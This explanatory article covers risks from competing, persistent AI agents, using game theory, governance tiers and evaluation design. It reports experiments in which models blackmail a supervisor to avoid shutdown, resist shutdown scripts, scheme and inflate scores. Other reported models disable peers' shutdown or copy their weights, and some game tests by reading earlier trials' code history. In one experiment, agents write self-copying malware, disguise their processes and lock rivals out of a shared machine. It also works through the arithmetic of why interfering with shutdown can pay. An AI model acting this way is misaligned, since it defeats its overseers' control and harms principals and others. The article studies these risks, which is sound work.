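# Risks from AI agents that compete with each other and run continuously across networks

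## Competing agents, continuous operation and single-agent tests

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to pursue a goal. It plans a step, carries it out with software tools, reads the result and plans again until the task ends. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and individuals use them to book travel and manage accounts. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it works. As more principals deploy agents, the agents increasingly meet in shared codebases, markets and online services, where an action that helps one principal may harm another. Some of these agents also run for days or weeks with nobody watching. Researchers who study multi-agent risk look for problems that can arise when agents interact but would not arise with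 one agent alone.

### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it, and it may pause for human approval at set points. The scaffold gives the model tools, access to outside services and memory. Because the model receives each outcome before it produces the next step, an agent can drop a failed strategy and try another, which a fixed workflow cannot do. This ability makes agents useful, but it also makes their behaviour hard to predict.

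Suppose two bicycle makers, Alder and Birch, need the same gear sets, and a wholesaler releases a batch of 100 online every night. Each company gives a purchasing agent a budget and tells it to buy as many sets as it can, as cheaply as it can. At eleven o'clock, Alder's agent reads the stock page, plans a bid and submits it through the wholesaler's ordering tool. The reply shows a higher bid from another buyer, so the agent plans again and raises its own. The other buyer is Birch's agent, which is running the same loop. Each agent observes the other's actions and responds to them, and by morning the price has changed a lot, though no human at either company decided on any of the bids.

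If the agents stop once the batch is gone, little of this lasts beyond the night. A persistent agent keeps its memory and goes on acting for days or weeks without a new human request each time. Alder's agent would then start the second night with a record of Birch's bids, a list of unfinished orders, working login credentials and perhaps a promise to the wholesaler. Its actions on Thursday depend on what it stored on Monday, including any errors. Reid and colleagues count this persistence as a risk factor on open networks because it lets agents accumulate information and resources.

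Small live examples exist. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) ran agents in a laboratory for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. The agents kept memory logs, sent email and posted on a shared Discord server. The team recorded at least ten significant security breaches. The study was meant to show that such weaknesses exist, not to estimate how often they occur, so the count is a poor guide to ordinary use. The AI Village, a public experiment that Reid and colleagues describe, has kept agents from several AI companies in a shared environment with lasting memory for more than a year. Its agents built a code repository where outside agents could contact them, and revised the repository's conventions when contacts went badly.

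Ordinary businesses were more cautious in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups and found that few organisations connect their agents on purpose. However, agents working for different employees do encounter each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Consumers' agents have also begun to use services that companies built for people. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a system in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an agent to complete a purchase. The components needed for Alder and Birch's overnight contest therefore exist, though nobody has shown that such contests are common.

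### Shared, opposed and mixed interests

Two agents form a multi-agent system if one can affect what the other does or knows, even if they never exchange messages. Alder's and Birch's agents, for example, affect each other only through the price.

How such a system can fail depends a good deal on whether the agents' objectives agree. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, defines a common-interest setting as one in which all agents rank every outcome in the same way. Two agents that both aim to get the gear sets for Alder have a common interest. Alder's agent and Birch's agent don't have one, because each aims to get the same gear sets for its own company.

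If the price were fixed and the companies were only dividing the 100 sets, every set that Alder gained would be one that Birch lost. Game theorists call this a constant-sum setting, in which the agents' interests are wholly opposed. If the price can move, the two companies still compete for sets, but both would gain from a lower price. This is a mixed-motive setting, in which interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Hammond and colleagues regard virtually all real strategic interactions of interest as mixed-motive. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that even a single company can create such a setting by accident, when agents that each pursue a sensible target together produce a worse result for the company as a whole. For example, one agent might have a target for low inventory and another a target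 for fast delivery.

A small table gives a precise example of the mixed case. Each gear set is worth 10 dollars more to either company than the wholesaler's opening price, and each agent submits one sealed bid, either the opening price ("low") or 4 dollars above it ("high"). The higher bidder takes all 100 sets, and equal bidders split them. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is by a player's own objective, which here is the company's gain in dollars.

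| | Birch bids low | Birch bids high |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder bids low** | Alder 500, Birch 500 | Alder 0, Birch 600 |
| **Alder bids high** | Alder 600, Birch 0 | Alder 300, Birch 300 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player its highest payoff, given what the other player does. Alder's best response is to bid high whatever Birch does, because it gains 600 instead of 500 if Birch bids low, and 300 instead of nothing if Birch bids high. The same is true for Birch. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing its choice alone. The only one in this table is for both to bid high and gain 300 each, although each would gain 500 if both bid low. Any game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. Both agents reach the worse result while working correctly and doing what their principals asked.

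The incentives change if the auction repeats every night. Suppose each agent bids low until the other first bids high, then bids high on every later night. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight of tomorrow's payoff relative to tonight's. Always bidding low is worth 500/(1 − δ). Switching to high bids brings 600 tonight and 300 on every later night, which is worth 600 + 300δ/(1 − δ). Neither agent gains by switching if δ is at least one third, an easy condition for a company that buys every night to meet. Two agents with memory can therefore keep bidding low, which two agents meeting only once have no incentive to do. They can also settle into bidding high every night, since that remains an equilibrium of the repeated game.

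The table describes incentives but does not predict what a language model will bid, since a model may depart from those incentives through error or habits picked up in training. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that it is contentious to picture agents as selecting among equilibria at all. Reid and colleagues use words such as "competing" and "colluding" for patterns of behaviour and their effects, without implying human-like intent. Experiments are needed to determine whether agents built on language models follow the incentives.

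### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents' objectives agree and whether anyone should want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same objective. Two of Alder's own agents might each order the full quantity because neither has a record of the other's order. In an experiment on driving, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, even though each model was following a sound rule. Copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The experimenters chose the conflicting rules deliberately, and the models are old. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination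 to ease as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another.

Hammond and colleagues do not expect the same improvement for conflict, which covers failures to cooperate in mixed-motive settings, because it stems from the agents' objectives, and more capable agents may pursue those to worse effect. They define conflict broadly, as any outcome that the parties could improve for at least one of them without making another worse off. This includes wars and lawsuits, but also an overfished lake. Alder's and Birch's agents would be in conflict if each kept reserving stock it did not need, to keep it from the other, until the wholesaler's site stopped taking orders. Hammond and colleagues also imagine a milder case, in which an assistant books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later.

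Collusion is cooperation that ought not to happen, usually because it harms a third party. In the bidding table, for example, two low bids are the best joint result for Alder and Birch, but they cost the wholesaler 400 dollars compared with two high bids. The wholesaler would see the buyers' cooperation as a cartel, and the equilibrium that is worse for the buyers as a market working as it should. Whether a group of agents has failed can therefore depend on whose interests one counts.

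Hammond and colleagues name seven risk factors that can lead to any of the three: information asymmetries, where one agent knows something another does not; network effects, where a small change in one agent or link alters the whole group; selection pressures, which can favour undesirable behaviour in training or use; destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between agents that adapt to each other; problems of commitment and trust; emergent agency, where the group has goals or abilities that no single agent has; and multi-agent security, meaning the new openings for attack that many connected agents create.

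### Who governs the agents

Besides incentives, it matters whether anyone has authority over all the agents involved. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by the least governance shared by any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. Alder can rewrite the instructions of both its purchasing agent and its inventory agent, and can shut them down. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a shared set of rules. The wholesaler might run a marketplace that admits agents only if they identify their principals and keep to a limit on bids. Alder could not inspect Birch's agent, but it could complain to the wholesaler, which could exclude that agent. In open environments, such as the public internet, there is no common authority. Alder's agent may be unable to tell whose agent it is dealing with, or whether the other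 party is an agent at all. Each successive tier adds risks to those of the one before and leaves a single company with less control.

A company's tier depends on where it deploys its agents, regardless of how capable they are, and the company can misjudge which tier it is in. Reid and colleagues warn of this risk in services designed for human customers. If a customer sends an agent instead, the company's own agent is dealing with one that the company does not govern, and failures from the outer tiers become possible in a system that the company had placed in the innermost tier.

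### What a single-agent test does

A careful developer tests an agent before any of these deployments. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) describes how such tests usually work. A task has defined inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt is a trial, and developers run several because a model's output varies from run to run. An agent that succeeds in 75 per cent of trials will pass three in a row only about 42 per cent of the time. Graders, which may be code, another language model or people, score the transcript (the full record of the trial) or the outcome (the final state of the environment). For example, if an agent reports that it has booked a flight, a grader scoring the outcome checks whether the booking is in the database.

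For Alder's agent, the environment might be a mock wholesaler with 100 gear sets, and the task might be to buy 50 of them within a budget. One grader would check the mock database for the order, and another would check whether the agent exceeded the spending limit. Each trial starts from a clean copy so that the agent can't use information left by earlier trials. Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by examining the code history from earlier trials. If a task requires conversation, a second model often plays the customer.

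Anthropic is mostly concerned with whether an agent does its job well. *Workerville* (2026), a paper on how organisational settings affect agents' safety, reports that safety benchmarks have used similar set tasks to look for harmful tool use, dangerous chains of actions and risky decisions. Here, a single-agent test means a safety evaluation in which one agent faces a task while other parties are absent, scripted or fixed.

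The precautions that make such a test reliable also remove most of the interaction between Alder and Birch. Nothing carries over from one night to the next, and no rival answers a bid with a higher one. The test fixes Birch's choice, so it examines only one column of the bidding table. Against a scripted rival that always bids low, Alder's agent bids high, gains 600 dollars and passes. Birch's agent would do the same in its own test. When the two agents bid against each other, each gains 300 dollars, a result that can't be seen from either test alone. Anthropic expects to have to adapt its techniques as agents come to collaborate in multi-agent systems.

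The central claim in this field is therefore that agents that each pass single-agent tests may still cause harm together. The 2025 report from the Gradient Institute puts it as "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that this is possible, since two programs can each be safe alone and unsafe as a pair. How often it happens with real agents, by what mechanisms and with how much damage are empirical questions. The evidence needs some care because a failure seen while agents interact may not be caused by the interaction. If Alder's agent also overspends against the mock wholesaler, for example, Birch's agent has nothing to do with the fault. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, therefore separates failures that interaction leaves unchanged, failures that it worsens,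 failures that appear only because of it, and failures involving a security property that exists only among several principals. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to run a matching comparison without the interaction. Many published evaluations show that a failure occurs but don't include this comparison.

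## Why agents defend the objectives they are given

An agent engages in goal defence when it protects its assigned objective, or its progress towards that objective, from interference. If Birch's agent reserves the gear sets that Alder's agent needs, Alder's agent might turn to another wholesaler, which is harmless, or try to get Birch's account suspended. It might also treat its own principal as the obstacle, for instance by rushing through an order that a manager at Alder is about to cancel.

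An agent may defend its objective because it reasons that interference puts the objective at risk, because it follows an old instruction literally, or because its training rewarded persistence. These causes can combine in one agent, but they call for different remedies. Most of the experiments test a single model against people who plan to shut it down or replace it, so they are better evidence that agents defend their objectives than of how agents treat rivals.

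### Instrumental reasoning

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a few such goals would be useful to almost any advanced AI system, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea more precisely in 2012. Alder's agent can't buy gear sets if it stops running, if it loses its budget or if someone rewrites its objective. It therefore has a reason to keep running, hold on to its resources and preserve its current goal. An agent that writes code or books flights has the same reasons, even if it doesn't fear shutdown or value its own existence.

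Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, breaks the argument about survival into a premise and two inferences. The premise is that, for a wide range of goals and situations, surviving improves an agent's chances of reaching its goal. The first inference is that agents with such goals are likely to pursue survival, and the second is that they are therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

A model by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad discusses, shows when an agent has an incentive to resist shutdown. Let g be the chance that someone presses the agent's shutdown button if the agent leaves it alone, and f the smaller chance if the agent interferes. Let U be the value of the outcome, by the agent's own objective, if it keeps running, and P the value if it stops. For an agent that maximises expected value, interfering raises that value by (g − f)(U − P), which is positive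 whenever U is greater than P. Suppose a night's bidding is worth 500 dollars to Alder's agent, stopping is worth nothing, and the agent can cut the chance of shutdown from 50 to 10 per cent by blocking a manager's messages. Interfering is then worth 0.4 × 500, or 200 dollars. Thornley derives the same preference for interfering from more general assumptions, one of which is that the agent gives no weight in itself to whether it has tampered with the button.

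Thorstad thinks this assumption often fails. An agent may have several goals, and one may be to respect what people want. Survival can help an agent buy gear sets and still be a poor choice given all its goals. In the example, an agent that counts defying its manager as a loss of more than 200 dollars leaves the messages alone.

If Alder tells its agent to stop, that is also evidence that carrying on would be worse for Alder than the agent had assumed, so the agent's estimate of U should fall, perhaps below P. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. The argument also rests on the assumption that agents are maximisers, and language models may not be.

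Thorstad disputes a much stronger claim, that it is difficult to build competent agents that would accept shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He does not expect opponents of that claim to deny that some AI systems sometimes resist shutdown. His objections are also weaker when applied to rival agents. A stop request from Alder gives its agent evidence about what is good for Alder, but when Birch's agent blocks an order, Alder's agent learns only what Birch's agent is trying to get. An agent could defer to its principal for the reasons Thorstad gives and still have a strong incentive to defend its goal against a competitor.

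Some experimental evidence links goals to misbehaviour. *SchemeArena* (2026) tested five agents for scheming, which means appearing to comply while advancing a hidden objective. The experimenters switched possible causes on and off separately. Some agents schemed even with every factor off, but adding a long-term goal had the largest effect and raised scheming to a high level in all five. The agents included OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini, which are now old models. However, companies do give long-term goals to agents they leave running for weeks.

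### Instructions that outlast their reasons

An agent can also defend an objective without considering its own survival. Suppose Alder tells its agent on Monday never to give up an order, and on Wednesday drops the bicycle model that needed the gear sets. An agent that takes Monday's instruction literally will keep outbidding Birch for parts Alder no longer wants.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of rigidity formally. Let C be the set of actions that the original instruction permits, and A* the set of actions that best serve the agent's main objective, given everything it has since learned. An agent is rigid if C and A* no longer share any actions and it still chooses from C.

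The experiment used three agents that traded shares for one user. An analyst read the news and prices, a planner proposed a trade, and a third agent turned the proposal into an order. In this design, protecting the user's capital took priority over following the user's opening instruction. In six of the twelve runs, that instruction was never to sell under any circumstances. In the other six, it was to buy or hold, based on a false claim that another company was about to acquire the firm. Over the following rounds, the user sent market updates that increasingly contradicted the instruction, and the team recorded when the agents first departed from it.

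Only one of the twelve runs changed course early. Of the six with the order never to sell, four held the shares in all four trading rounds, one in three rounds, and one in a single round. The order also made the analyst tend to treat pessimistic news as neutral before the planner saw it. The agents could abandon a strategy when the evidence became overwhelming, as when trading was halted, but usually after heavy losses. Huang and colleagues suggest setting thresholds in advance, so that evidence of a certain strength forces the agents to reconsider.

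The experiment had only twelve runs, and all of them included the opening instruction, so the agents' ordinary reluctance to sell may account for part of the result. "Under any circumstances" is also a strong phrase, and some users who wrote it would be angry with an agent that sold. The team didn't give the whole job to one agent for comparison, so the experiment can't establish whether the pipeline made the agents more rigid. It does make it plausible that an agent will follow an outdated instruction at its principal's expense, and a rival's protests are unlikely to influence it more than its principal's losses did.

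### Training for persistence

Developers now train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Agents that give up at the first obstacle succeed less often, so persistence can become a habit. An agent may then resist interference without working out each time why the interference would be bad for its goal.

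Training may also leave open how an agent will act in new situations. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár studied a model in which an agent faces an unfamiliar choice between shutting down and moving on to other states, some of which it can revisit indefinitely. If shutdown is best under one reward function, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these recurring states produces another function under which shutdown is no longer best, provided the agent gives enough weight to the future. Both functions fit the training equally well, because the swap changes only rewards that training never tested. If every reward function that fits the training is equally likely, adding more recurring states can therefore make the probability that the agent accepts shutdown arbitrarily small. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because present models apply lessons from familiar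 situations to new ones, just as a person who has learned not to steal goats would not steal an unattended snake either. The theorem is sound, but it gives little guidance on how a trained language model will behave.

More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's training of Claude to resist adversarial agents, which Anderson describes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation. After this training, Claude treated its rivals dishonestly and aggressively in a simulated business contest. Anthropic attributed this to the combination of that training and other training specific to business, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out for Claude Opus 4.8. Because the company removed the two together, the behaviour can't be attributed to either one alone. Mistreating a rival is also different from resisting a principal. Anderson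 suggests that the pressure to withstand exploitation may tie agents more firmly to their current goal and so make them harder to correct, but he does not measure this effect.

### Blackmail and shutdown experiments

Two sets of experiments from 2025 made goal defence widely known. In the first, Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where they could read sensitive information and send emails on their own. According to the highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave each model a harmless business goal and tested whether it would act against the company when it faced replacement or when the company's new direction conflicted with that goal. In the best-known scenario, Claude learned from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the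 shutdown.

The control tests are better evidence of the cause than the blackmail itself. The law firm DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) reports that either a goal conflict or a threat of replacement was enough to trigger harmful acts, and that the models behaved ethically when Anthropic removed both. Instructions such as "do not blackmail" made the behaviour less common but did not stop it.

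Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that in the same test Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96 per cent of trials, and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in none. But the system card for Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, notes that the model often remarked that it was in a test, and that Anthropic therefore didn't trust the results as a guide to real situations of that kind. A later Anthropic follow-up using a broader range of simulated workplaces found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, so some related behaviours evidently remain despite the better results on the original scenarios.

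Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a simpler experiment, described by Thorstad. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to request each new one. Partway through, the models saw a notice that the next request would run a script to shut them down. The team counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the team added an instruction to allow shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in 2 per cent of trials, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. A clearer instruction to comply even if this interrupted its task reduced Grok 4's rate only to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the model was told that the shutdown instruction took priority over literally any other instruction.

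### Ambiguous instructions and role-play

A model in Palisade's experiment had been told both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and it couldn't do both. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) argue that the ambiguity of these instructions explains the model's resistance better than a drive to survive does. They built a similar environment at Google DeepMind and changed the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the share of 1,000 episodes in which the model complied at once.

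| Instructions and timing | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning; shutdown notice interrupts the task | 7% |
| Advance warning that a notice may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions; notice comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

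The last two rows are the most informative. The model complied every time in both cases, as did o3 and o4-mini in 500 episodes each. If it valued survival for its own sake, the prospect of a wipe should have increased its resistance, and finishing the maths should not have ended it. Its written reasoning is also consistent with a focus on the task rather than survival. When it failed to comply after an advance warning, the reasoning included statements that it had to complete its task or at least save its progress. The reasoning also often raised the possibility that getting past the notice was the real puzzle.

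Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any action other than immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to submit answers early, so the figure of 7 per cent doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged shutdown in the other 93 per cent of episodes. Their successful prompt changed both the priority of shutdown and the explanation of how to comply, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributed. Even with no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and that limit applies only to the exact wording tested. They found Palisade's clarified prompts less effective than their own, and they do not claim that theirs would work elsewhere.

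These results are strong evidence against a survival drive in this environment, but much weaker evidence against goal defence. A model that resists shutdown because it has maths left to do is protecting its task. Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete the task. One commenter on the post called this narrow instrumental convergence, in which the agent resists because shutdown would stop a particular task, as opposed to a general tendency to preserve itself. Another replied that the narrow kind is dangerous enough, because an agent can rediscover the value of staying on each time it receives a new goal.

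They also disagreed about the remedy. Much of the danger looks manageable if a model reliably obeys a written rule that its principal's wishes come first. But the principal would have to foresee which harmful measures to rule out, and a rule about shutdown doesn't cover whether Alder's agent may cancel Birch's orders.

The blackmail results are harder to explain by ambiguity. In one variant from Anthropic's study, the models had no explicit goal, and the emails assured them that the replacement would have the same priorities. Most still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so removing them must harm it. Some distrusted the assurance, and some asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

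One possible explanation is role-play. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company's later view that the behaviour originated in internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving. On that account, a model that finds a scandal and a deadline in its inbox continues a familiar story. This explanation would help a developer decide what to change in training, but an agent with a working email account can do the same damage whether or not it is role-playing.

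Evidence from 2026 confirms how much the wording of prompts matters. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being shut down*, reports a Google DeepMind study in which sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing once the prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal. Businesses' prompts almost never contained such language. But *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals* found that phrases encouraging long-term thinking and agency had opposite effects on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, depending on the rest of the prompt. Developers therefore can't assume that a phrase that is safe in one prompt will be safe in another.

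### Models that protect other models

In 2026, Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues tested whether models would also protect each other. In experiments that Kahn describes, they gave a model a routine job at a fictional company, such as grading another model's work or clearing files from a server. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The prompts included no instruction to protect the other model and did not stress the importance of any goal.

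All seven models in Kahn's account protected their peers to some degree, by inflating scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying the peer's weight files. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer with which it had a good working history in 99.7 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 objected openly and refused the task. Gemini 3 Pro also protected itself more often when a peer was present, disabling its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials, compared with 1 per cent without a peer.

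An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed that models favour their peers, and do so more when they have a good working history with them. The rates it measured for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different figures when it retested Gemini 3 Flash. When the replication replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, the models protected the human to a similar extent.

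That comparison makes loyalty among AI systems an unlikely explanation. It fits better with a reluctance to cause harm that the agents apply too broadly, though neither team has established the cause. Protecting a peer isn't strictly goal defence, since it doesn't help with the assigned job and often spoils it. But it creates a practical problem for Alder if the company relies on one agent to report another's failures.

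### Resisting rivals and accepting correction

Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to be stopped, corrected or redirected by its principal. Nate Soares and colleagues set out the idea in 2015. They said a corrigible agent should obey a stop button, avoid deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. A company in a competitive market also needs an agent that rivals can't talk out of its objective. These requirements conflict when the agent can't tell whether an instruction comes from its principal or a rival.

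Suppose Alder's agent receives a message to stop bidding, which may come from Alder or from Birch's agent posing as Alder. Obeying a forgery costs Alder 500 dollars in lost purchases, and ignoring a genuine order costs 4,500 dollars in parts it can't use. If p is the probability that the message is genuine, obeying is better when 4,500p exceeds 500(1 − p), that is, when p is above 10 per cent. If Birch's agent sends twenty forgeries for every genuine order, p is about 5 per cent, and the agent serves Alder best by ignoring every such message, including the genuine ones. Training in a market full of forgeries could teach an agent to ignore all orders to stop.

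A channel that only Alder can use, such as cryptographically signed messages, removes much of this conflict because the agent can obey signed orders and ignore unsigned ones. Signatures don't help if the agent resists an order it has verified, or if a rival deceives the manager who signs it. They also can't guarantee that a model trained to resist pressure from rivals will yield when its principal objects.

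Developers could instead train agents to be indifferent to shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad examines, trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid without preferring a long game to a short one. An ordinary agent learns to press a button that prolongs the game if this brings more coins. Cullen's agents chose at random between the two lengths, then collected as many coins as they could in the time they had. Thorstad objects that the method gives up whatever the agent could have achieved by continuing, a loss that can be arbitrarily large. The method might have another drawback in a market, since an agent with no preference for staying on has little reason to stop Birch's agent from switching it off.

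Deference can also be dangerous. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training its agents to work under a coordinating agent was one reason they deferred to other agents during an unauthorised cyberattack in July 2026. Agents can also hold to their goals too firmly. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents with conflicting goals for one codebase sabotaged each other. Even if each agent strikes the right balance, principals may not be able to control a group of them, because, as Anderson notes, individually corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible.

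## How incompatible goals escalate into sabotage

When two principals give their agents incompatible goals for the same system, each agent's ordinary work interferes with the other's. In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave agents conflicting goals for one codebase. Each agent's instruction would have been harmless if that agent had worked alone, and nobody asked for sabotage.

### The migration experiment

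The agents had to migrate a backend, the part of a program that runs on a server, to another programming language. The original was in Python and ran on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer. Anthropic put three instances of one Claude model on three other virtual machines. It told one to migrate the backend to Rust, another to Go and another to TypeScript, so at most one could fully succeed.

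None of the agents knew at the start that the others existed. They also had no ready-made way to talk to each other, according to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and observed each for four hours. The models included Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

Most instructions have unstated limits. Anthropic gives the example of a request for new shoes, which implies a size and a budget. Similarly, a request to migrate a backend implies that the agent shouldn't wreck a colleague's work in the process. The experiment made this limit harder to respect, because the colleagues' work kept getting in the agent's way.

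The conflict began during ordinary work, when one agent installed its version of the backend and displaced whatever another agent had running there. The other agent found that its work had stopped, with no explanation.

The agents then usually misjudged the cause of the interference. According to Anthropic, all the models quickly assumed that somebody was impeding them on purpose, although the other agents were following their own instructions and were just as puzzled.

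After the agents inferred that their rivals were hostile, they protected their own work and began to damage their rivals'. They wrote programs that repeatedly searched for competing processes and stopped them. They disguised their own programs as routine system tools or as the work of another agent. Some of the code was malware that copied itself, and it became more aggressive as the conflict went on. Automation probably made the escalation harder to stop, because a program that attacks in a loop keeps running while the agent that wrote it does other work.

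The most drastic measure was to lock the other agents out of the shared machine. One Mythos Preview agent considered this, weighing the harm it might do to real colleagues against an endless contest that would leave the live system unusable. By this reasoning, the damage from the conflict justifies ending it by force, and each of the other agents could have reasoned the same way.

The agents were defending a goal, which was to finish their tasks. Nobody had threatened to shut them down or replace them, so the result is not evidence of a drive to survive.

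### How the episodes ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended. It counted an episode as settled by force if one agent won by locking out the others, and by passivity if all but one refused to continue. A truce required every agent to agree to stand down or settle the matter another way. In the remaining episodes, the agents never settled the conflict.

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce.

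The agents could reach truces once they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They left messages for each other in text files or in notes attached to code changes. In many cases they apologised, removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

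The figure for Mythos 5 understates the conflict in these episodes. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and negotiated. Anthropic counted these as truces because it classified episodes by their final state. Even a temporary lockout can do harm. If Birch's agent locks Alder's out of the wholesaler's ordering system at eleven o'clock and apologises at midnight, Alder has missed that night's gear sets. An agent that has just shown it can remove the others also negotiates from a stronger position, so the lockout may have influenced their agreement.

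Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. The two models also seem to be poor at coordinating in general, even when all the agents share a goal. In another experiment, Anthropic asked groups of 80 agents to build a computer game together. Agents running on these two models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few of the changes made it into the game. The long conflicts in the migration experiment may therefore reflect poor coordination as much as aggression.

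Newer models resolved their conflicts faster, but they could also use force faster. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a June 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found that the model occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 did. The model could do this and still have a high rate of truces if it acts first and agrees to a truce afterwards.

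### The security dilemma

Scholars of international relations have long studied how parties that would prefer peace can end up fighting. In a security dilemma, the steps one party takes to protect itself make another less safe, and the other responds in kind. Each may then see the other's precautions as proof of hostility.

Suppose the wholesaler gives Alder's and Birch's agents administrator rights on a shared server, where each agent maintains its own company's ordering program. Each agent can either show restraint by leaving the other's program alone or attack by disabling the other's access. The payoffs below measure how good each outcome is for the two companies.

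| | Birch shows restraint | Birch attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder shows restraint** | Alder 4, Birch 4 | Alder 0, Birch 3 |
| **Alder attacks** | Alder 3, Birch 0 | Alder 2, Birch 2 |

If both agents show restraint, both programs run well. If only one attacks, its program keeps running, but it gets 3 instead of 4 because it spends effort on the attack and has to maintain the server alone. The other agent loses everything. If both attack, each program runs only some of the time.

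In the earlier bidding example, bidding high was the best response whatever the rival did. Here, each agent does best by matching the other, whether the other shows restraint or attacks. Mutual restraint and mutual attack are therefore both Nash equilibria, and an agent's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Suppose Alder's agent estimates a probability p that Birch's agent will attack. The expected value to Alder is then 4(1 − p) for restraint and 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p, for attacking, so attacking is better when p is above one third. An agent with no idea what to expect might set p at one half. It would then expect 2 from restraint and 2.5 from attacking, so it would attack, even though both companies would be better off if neither attacked.

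The risk that a rival will attack pre-emptively can be enough to push an agent past its threshold for attacking first. Suppose Alder's agent estimates a 20 per cent chance that Birch's agent is hostile and, if it is not, a 20 per cent chance that it will attack anyway to pre-empt an attack by Alder's. The total probability of an attack is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36 per cent. Alder's agent would have held back at 20 per cent, but at 36 per cent it attacks.

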